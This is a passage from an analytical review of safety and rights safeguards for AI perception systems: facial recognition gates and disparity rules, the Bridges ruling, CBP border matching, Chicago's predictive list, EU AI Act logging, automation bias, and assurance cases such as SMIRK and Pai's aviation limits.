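Niazi and colleagues' gate sits between the inference and the intervention. It takes the network's output, an estimate σ of its uncertainty, an alarm for drift or unfamiliar inputs, and the rights constraints. It then works through three cases in order:

1. **The alarm is on, or σ exceeds a set maximum.** The gate blocks any high-consequence action and generates an explanation of what would have changed the result. It calls in a human reviewer with authority to override, and logs a failed rights check.
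2. **The evidence is good enough, but the action would break a rights constraint.** The gate blocks the action, produces the information a person would need to challenge it, and logs the violation.
3. **Neither problem applies.** The gate allows a limited action and logs the justification and evidence.

The order of the checks is a weakness. Suppose a camera takes a blurred picture of a man whom the police had no legal basis to put on the watchlist. The gate sends the case to a reviewer because of the blur and never reaches the watchlist check. If the reviewer decides the faces match and overrides the block, officers may stop the man unlawfully. Checking the rights constraints first would prevent this.

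An error with low uncertainty also passes the uncertainty check. If a passer-by closely resembles a wanted person, σ may be low, and the algorithm as written requires human review only when uncertainty is high or the alarm is on. The gate runs after the camera has scanned the face, so it cannot enforce a limit on scanning. Niazi and colleagues therefore require separate rules on where cameras may operate and who may be on a watchlist.

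### The disparity rule

A second mechanism pauses the system when its errors fall too unevenly on different groups. With FP_g and FN_g as the false-alarm and miss rates for group g, Niazi and colleagues define

Δ = the largest difference between any two groups in FP, or in FN

If Δ exceeds a tolerance τ, the system must pause or reduce high-consequence actions until people review the problem. It may keep making and monitoring inferences.

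Test results published by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in December 2025 show how the rule would work. The laboratory tested the software British police use to search custody photographs for a suspect's face. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The largest gap is 5.46 percentage points, so the rule would pause the system if the tolerance were 1 point.

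The rule works less well for live cameras, where false alarms are much rarer. If a camera wrongly flags one in 100,000 people from one group and one in 1,000 from another, it will raise about 1 false alarm per 100,000 passers-by from the first group and 100 from the second. Yet the two rates differ by 0.099 percentage points, far below the tolerance. Miss rates of 10% for one group and 12% for the other would pause the same system, although a miss leads to no wrongful stop. An agency would do better to set separate tolerances for the two kinds of error and to compare false-alarm rates by their ratio.

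Police may also reject a pause because they would lose leads. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered a higher match threshold for custody searches to reduce the bias, but reversed the order after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

### The minimum event record

For every intervention that significantly burdens someone, Niazi and colleagues want the system to record at least:

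- the model and its version
- the state of the monitoring, including any drift alarms
- the rule and constraint that authorised the intervention
- whether the human reviewer accepted or overrode the result, with reasons where required

The person affected should also receive the decision, its legal basis, a short explanation and instructions for seeking a review. These records would help with an appeal, but the minimum list omits the captured picture, the watchlist picture and the similarity score. Without them, a reviewer could tell who approved a stop but not whether the two faces looked alike. For border checks, Niazi and colleagues do add the match confidence and the reason for escalating.

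### What the court decided in Bridges

Niazi and colleagues' main example of a failure of sensing scope is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. The force had used live facial recognition at public events about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist of several hundred people and immediately deleted the data if it found no match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on any watchlist, challenged two deployments in Cardiff and the force's ongoing trial of the technology.

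The Court found that the force's use of the cameras was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules left officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One policy document allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. For camera locations, the judges suggested that a policy could, for instance, require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be present.

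Niazi and colleagues read this part of the judgment correctly. The defect was in the rules for using the camera, so even a perfectly accurate one would have been unlawful to use. But they go too far in presenting the case as a failure of scope alone, since Bridges also won on two other grounds. The force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not met its duty under equality law to consider whether the software might discriminate.

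The Court noted that there was no clear evidence of bias in this software, but the force had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to check. The manufacturer had declined to release details of its training data on commercial grounds, which the judges said was understandable but did not excuse the force. Better testing could not have fixed the defective watchlist rules, but it was part of what the equality duty required. The ruling therefore concerns whether a system's inferences can be audited as well as what it may sense.

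A police officer had testified that he saw no bias. He had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false:

| | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 84 | 82% |

These figures do not show which sex had the higher risk of a false alert, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. A woman's risk was about a third lower than a man's if half the passers-by were women, but about 58% higher if only 30% were. The force could not supply the numbers because the system had deleted the data on everyone it did not match.

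The Court considered that deletion crucial to any lawful scheme. The deletion protected privacy, but it also obstructed an audit for bias. A force can avoid this conflict by testing the system on volunteers who have consented to having their sex and ethnicity recorded.

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, judging the potential benefits great and the impact on Bridges minor. It declared the use unlawful but did not order the force to stop permanently. Niazi and colleagues' phrase "judicially invalidated" is therefore accurate for the rules governing the force's trial but not for the technology.

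### British police use since the ruling

In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance on who may go on a watchlist and where forces may deploy the cameras. Parliament had passed no law specifically on the subject when the government began consulting on one in December 2025. The government was also expanding police use, announcing ten new camera vans in August 2025 and saying in January 2026 that the number would rise to 50.

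The software has become far more accurate in use. The Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten (0.5%) were false. Of the alerts the South Wales officer had reviewed, 72% were false.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. If a third of the people scanned were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 0.3% of the time; if half were Black, it would be about 5% of the time. The interpretation again depends on the racial make-up of the crowd, and the system deleted the crowd's data.

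In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory ran controlled tests of the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan and South Wales police. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds. A force that lowers the threshold to catch more suspects can therefore introduce a bias that the tests did not find at 0.6, even if the network is unchanged.

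### Face matching at American borders

Niazi and colleagues' second case is the face matching that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs with airlines. A camera at the boarding gate photographs each traveller, and software compares the picture with passport and visa photographs of the people on the passenger list. If it finds no match, airline staff check the passport by hand. Niazi and colleagues argue that the main risk is that rushed staff will treat the software's result as a command.

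GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, contains little support for that diagnosis. Its auditors watched five flights board and saw staff bypass the software for some travellers, such as children and people in wheelchairs. Partly because of such choices, in CBP's own 2019 test the system photographed only about 80% of the travellers it was meant to cover, short of the required 97%. However, these observations come from boarding gates and do not show how officers behave in secondary screening.

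The software itself correctly matched 98% of travellers and matched 0.0092% to the wrong person. On a flight with 200 passengers, about four would need a manual check. On one flight that the auditors watched, poor cameras and lighting left about a quarter of passengers unmatched, which would be 50 out of 200. CBP reported that demographic variables had a negligible effect on accuracy, but it had no data on race or ethnicity.

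Travellers' difficulty in refusing was a clearer problem. One gate in Las Vegas had used the system for about two months without a privacy sign. Other signs told people to ask for "alternative procedures" without describing them. Privacy groups told the auditors that staff had warned some travellers they could face extra scrutiny or be denied boarding if they opted out. Airlines were forbidden to keep the photographs, but CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners.

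GAO's web page for *Facial Recognition* (2020) lists four of the report's five recommendations as implemented. CBP improved its notices, began regular audits of its partners and set up reports that show when performance falls too low. It dealt with the fifth by dropping the 97% requirement, saying it could not make airlines photograph everyone. An agency could drop a disparity rule in the same way if it sets the tolerance it has to meet.

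The programme has since become larger and less voluntary. According to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025), CBP had tried the exit checks at 57 airports, up from 27 in May 2020. Under the rule described in MIT's *DHS Announces Final Rule to Implement Biometric Entry/Exit Program* (2025), CBP has been able to collect facial biometrics from all non-citizens on entry and exit since 26 December 2025. Before then, foreign travellers could decline when an airline did the matching at departure. US citizens can still opt out.

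### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police spent about ten years developing models to predict who would become a victim or an offender in a shooting. Niazi and colleagues use the resulting list to illustrate a feedback loop. Suppose two people commit the same offences, but officers visit one eight times a year and the other four times. If half the visits lead to an arrest, the first person has four arrests and the second has two. A score based on the number of arrests would rate the first person as twice the risk, and police would send more officers to him. Dividing arrests by visits would give both people the same rate, which is roughly what Niazi and colleagues mean by separating risk from the intensity of policing.

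A feedback loop is plausible, but the official review does not establish that one operated in Chicago. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the list and its successor, which had received $3.8 million in federal grants. Community Resource Hub's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* lists the main concerns: unreliable scores, poorly trained officers, weak access controls and no long-term plan. The inspectors also worried that interventions might have penalised people for arrests that did not lead to convictions. Such penalties could be part of a feedback loop, but the concerns do not include the loop itself.

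*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examined an early version of the list and found that people on it were no more likely than a comparison group to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The difference in arrests is consistent with a feedback loop, but it would also arise if officers used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

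Chicago police retired the Strategic Subject List in November 2019, the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020) reports. The police said the scores quickly went out of date and took too long to update, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. By then, the databases covered more than 300,000 people, disproportionately people of colour, according to the ACLU of Illinois.

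### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. One of the South Wales watchlists, which contained in effect every suspect in the force's area, would not have met these conditions. The ban does not cover border control.

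Since the same date, the Act has also banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Chicago's list used records of arrests and shootings, so a similar list might escape this ban.

For remote biometric identification that remains legal, the Act requires automatic logs. They differ from Niazi and colleagues' minimum record:

| Item | Niazi and colleagues | AI Act |
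|---|---|---|
| Model version and drift alarms | Yes | Not in the specific list |
| Legal rule that authorised the action | Yes | Not in the specific list |
| Human review | Decision, and reasons where required | Identity of the reviewers |
| Start and end of each use | No | Yes |
| Database searched | No | Yes |
| Picture that led to the match | No | Yes |

An investigator would want both the Act's log, to compare the faces again, and Niazi and colleagues' record, to see why the agency thought it could act.

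The Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the EU or a member state may waive this for policing and border control. Under the version passed in 2024, the duties on logging and human oversight were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

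Both the Act and the gate algorithm rely on people to catch the software's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

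A second reviewer may not solve the problem. In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. The participants were students in a simulator, not police officers, and the crews worked together, whereas the AI Act calls for two reviewers to work separately. But if both reviewers know that the software has reported a match, they will probably make the same errors.

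People find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces even without pressure to defer to a system. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked participants to decide which of the candidates proposed by the software, if any, matched a passport photograph. Participants were wrong about half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work did no better than students, but specially trained examiners had an error rate about 20 percentage points lower. Training and selecting reviewers therefore matter at least as much as giving them the authority to override the software.

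The Court in Bridges shared this doubt about human review. South Wales Police had cited its human check as a safeguard, and the judges replied that people also make mistakes when identifying others. At one of the Cardiff deployments, two of ten matches were false, and the judgment records no intervention for one of the false matches. This suggests that the officers who reviewed the other false match missed the error.

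### Cost, legal judgment and the lack of a trial

Critics say such safeguards cost money and slow agencies down. Niazi and colleagues answer that agencies that skip them later face lawsuits, lost trust and cancelled programmes, but they give no figures. Human review, at least, should add little delay for live cameras. The Metropolitan Police had about ten alerts per deployment in the year to September 2025, few enough to check each one carefully. Continuous monitoring and outside audits are more expensive. CBP completed only four or five assessments of its partners' systems a year in 2021 and 2022.

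A harder objection to answer is that legal standards do not translate into conditions a computer can test. Software can check whether a court has issued a warrant for someone on a watchlist, but not whether scanning thousands of shoppers to find him strikes a fair balance between their rights and the public interest, which is the last part of the test in Bridges. The Court treated that balance as a matter of judgment, not arithmetic. A gate could therefore confirm only that an official had recorded a judgment that the scan was proportionate, and a careless official could record one for every deployment.

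Niazi and colleagues accept that turning proportionality into a workable constraint, without reducing it to a score, is a problem for future research. Their gate still has some value here, because a court can examine a written reason.

Nobody has yet tried the framework on a working system. Its three case studies cover past failures whose outcomes were already known, so they show that the framework can describe those failures but not that it would have prevented them. Niazi and colleagues call for experiments on which explanations and override procedures reduce automation bias under time pressure. A police force could run one by adding known false matches to its reviewers' training sessions and counting how many the reviewers reject with and without the gate.

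## Assurance cases and certification, which combine the evidence

Before the braking car goes on sale, someone has to decide whether the evidence about it is enough. The reasoning behind that decision is set out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes a safety case as an assurance case whose claim concerns safety. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to the British safety rules that followed the Windscale nuclear accident of the 1950s.

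### An argument for the braking car

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one. Circles refer to the evidence, and ovals marked "A" contain assumptions. Arrows run from each claim to its support, so a reviewer can follow any claim down to a test report or see that the support is missing.

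The top claim for the braking car might be that, on dry rural roads at up to 20 m/s, automatic braking keeps the risk to pedestrians and following traffic below the agreed limit. The strategy is to argue for each of the three constraints separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing scope:** the car can always stop within its reliable detection range | Stopping-distance calculation; detection ranges measured in different light and weather; tests of slowing in fog | The car notices when its detection range shrinks |
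| **Inference auditability:** a second sensor exposes dangerous errors, and investigators can reconstruct them | Experiments with known misses; a trial investigation using only the stored records | The two sensors rarely fail together |
| **Actuation gate:** the car brakes when the estimated gap falls to 50 metres, unless a second sensor positively shows a clear path | Proof based on a perception contract; track tests; counts of needless braking | The network never overestimates the critical distance by more than 6.7 metres |

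These claims don't establish the top claim by themselves. They don't cover people hidden behind parked vans, for example, so the case also needs a hazard analysis to find such gaps.

The first and third claims also share an assumption about grip. On a slippery road, the car needs far more than the usual 43.3 metres to stop, and both claims fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that an assurance case should identify such shared assumptions.

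### SMIRK, a case published in full

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in simulation. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages and calls for 34 items of evidence.

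When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

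Engineers who had not helped to build the networks tested them on 208,884 new simulated pictures.

| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per picture, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

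The testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, although the complete component failed the last one as originally worded. The anomaly detector was needed to meet the limit on false alarms, but it made misses at close range about 18 times as common.

Most of those extra misses were pictures of a male road worker, who appeared in the test pictures along with a businesswoman and a child. Over all distances, the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were pictures of the road worker. With the detector in place, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of pictures and the woman in 0.13%, probably because the training data contained only three human figures, none of them a road worker.

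This matters because SMIRK is supposed to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and because it never rechecks an object it has rejected as an anomaly. The published log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and poor anomaly detection at close range, but not the road worker. SMIRK did brake for him in all four scripted drives in which he appeared.

SMIRK braked in all 25 scripted drives with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car started at 16 m/s and was moving at 15.99 m/s when it hit a running woman. The drive still counted as a pass because the test required only that SMIRK begin braking.

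The case also doesn't connect its limits to an acceptable number of injuries. Borg and colleagues took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and based the limits on misses and false alarms on earlier research. They tested for needless braking only with simple shapes such as cubes and cones, and they acknowledge that simulated scenes contain too little variety for this purpose. An early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole picture. It showed promise in recognising nightfall and heavy fog but could not reject the simple shapes, so the team replaced it with one that examines only the area around the detected object.

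### Newer cases and where their limits come from

Later research has tried to quantify the argument itself. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) multiplies three rates: how often a critical situation arises, how often perception errs in it, and how often such an error causes a crash. It assumes one critical situation every 500 metres, an error rate of 0.23 and, to be cautious, that every hazardous error causes a crash. The product is about 5 crashes per 10,000 pictures, which would mean 18 crashes an hour at ten pictures a second.

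The figure is an upper bound that exceeds any car's actual crash rate, so it is too loose to show that the system is safe. The assurance case leaves the acceptable limit to the user and the final judgment to a human expert. It also excludes two sets of conditions because they lie outside the design domain, so the result applies only if the car avoids them.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) starts from known weaknesses of learned components and turns each into requirements that engineers can test. Its example is a network that finds the track ahead of a driverless regional train.

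Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a limit from a safety objective, the step missing from SMIRK. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Because the pilots also watch for signs, he treats a missing alert as a minor failure. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign about twice in 10,000 encounters.

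The system takes 12 pictures of each sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of seven or more misses is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

This probability equals the permitted two in 10,000 when p = 0.124. Pai therefore sets the limit on p at 0.1, where the probability is about one in 20,000, so a network that misses a sign in one picture out of ten can be good enough.

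Pai gives reasons for assuming independence, but the result is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the network misses 1% of signs in every picture taken of them, perhaps because they are faded, and misses the other signs in 9.1% of pictures. Its average miss rate is still 10%, so it passes the test. But the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

Pai also calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent pictures to estimate the miss rate closely enough. Successive pictures from one taxi run show nearly the same scene, so testers would need many different signs, airports and lighting conditions to reach that number.

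### What the standards ask for in late 2026

Aviation authorities have traditionally set numerical failure rates for hardware only. For software, they require a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more serious. Pai expects learned components to need both kinds of requirement, and notes that current guidance does not explain how to turn a safety objective into a limit on a network's errors.

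The main standards and proposals for cars and aircraft differ in what they cover and how far they have got.

| Document | Perception | Records | Fallback | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the model and its data | Evidence for an assurance argument | Design measures that control failures | Published 2024; due for revision |
| UL 4600 | Requirements for sensors and object tracking | Safety case and performance indicators | No reliance on a human supervisor | Third edition, 2023 |
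| European aviation proposals | Representative data; tested performance in a declared domain | Monitoring of drift, degradation and incidents | Alerts, override and recovery that people can actually use | Not yet final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Process for developing learned components | Not yet final | Not yet final | Draft |

**Road vehicles.** ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers learned components in production cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers start with the safety argument and requirements, then turn to the data and the model.

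ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. By October it had registered two parts of a planned full standard. One covers definitions, and the other, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, covers general requirements. Work on a companion report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began only in June 2026, so manufacturers still have to justify their own measures.

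UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that, unlike traditional UL standards, UL 4600 requires a safety case. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate. Because it assumes that nobody is supervising the driving, a manufacturer can't rely on an attentive driver as the fallback, the way Uber did in Tempe.

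**Aircraft.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. A September overview (EASA, 2026) lists new draft guidance from June among the agency's publications, but not the second proposal. It also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

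EASA also expects developers to show that a network will work on new data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) looks for evidence of this inside a network that locates runways. It breaks the network's internal activity into interpretable parts and checks whether predictions rely on the content of the scene or on its visual style. This check could reveal that a network depends on the wrong features, but it doesn't bound the error in the estimated position.

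The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for learned components in aviation, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a report on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

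### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that it was already safe.

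Independent review is the usual safeguard and is worth having, but SMIRK had independent testers and a published assurance case, and its results still used a looser limit than its requirements set. Reviewers need to look for reasons the claim might be false, as well as check that each item of evidence exists.

Some methods require a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as "the monitor may reject people in work clothes". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic approach, this search can suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under one method, Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete until its team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*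 (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end driving system. The method makes doubts visible, but a team under pressure to release a product can still accept too many of them.

Another reply is to keep testing the case after release. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. For the braking car, one indicator could be the share of approaches to a pedestrian in which the network overestimates the critical distance by more than 6.7 metres, with a threshold of, say, one in 100,000. If 1,000 cars each approach 20 pedestrians a day, the manufacturer gets 20,000 measurements daily and can detect a problem long before crash statistics would show it. The indicator works only if a second sensor measures the true distance, and it misses pedestrians whom neither sensor detects.

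These replies are plausible, but there appears to be no study that compares accident rates with and without assurance cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) concerns what makes practitioners trust a case, not whether cases reduce accidents. In *Towards efficacy hypotheses for safety cases* (2020), Graydon was still working on hypotheses that research on effectiveness could test. Comparing an industry before and after it adopts safety cases would give only weak evidence, since new rules often bring better equipment and more inspections too. It would be more practical to plant known defects in a design, have some teams write an assurance case and others use another review method, and count the defects each group finds.

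### When field data contradict a proof

Suppose the braking car's indicator shows that, in one day, the network overestimated the critical distance by up to 10 metres in three of 20,000 approaches, all in low sun. If the true rate were at the threshold of one in 100,000, three or more such errors would occur only about 0.1% of the time. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer supports the claim about the gate in low sun, because its assumption is false there.

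A crash-free fleet record doesn't restore the claim, because few of the miles were driven in low sun with a pedestrian in the car's path. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the items depend on each other or apply to different conditions.

The engineers should first check the second sensor, since it may be the one that is wrong. If the errors are real, they should withdraw the claim for low sun and limit the car's speed there while they investigate. If the car brakes at an estimated 50 metres and the estimate is 10 metres too high, it must stop within 40 metres, which limits its speed to 19.1 m/s. But later errors could be larger than the three observed. Allowing for 15 metres lowers the limit to 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

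This repair adds an assumption to the claim about sensing scope, that the car can recognise low sun. If it cannot do so reliably, the lower speed limit must apply all the time. The engineers could instead keep the speed at 20 m/s and brake at an estimated 58.3 metres. That would cause more needless braking, so the earlier counts of it would no longer apply.

Either change therefore affects claims that the field data did not contradict. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research that found engineers mostly manage such changes by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence supports which claim. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes a partly automatic alternative for a self-parking car. This method represents the argument in a form software can process and links confidence in each claim to evidence from the model and its operation.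 Software could then identify the claims that depend on the 6.7-metre bound, but engineers would still have to decide what new evidence each needs.
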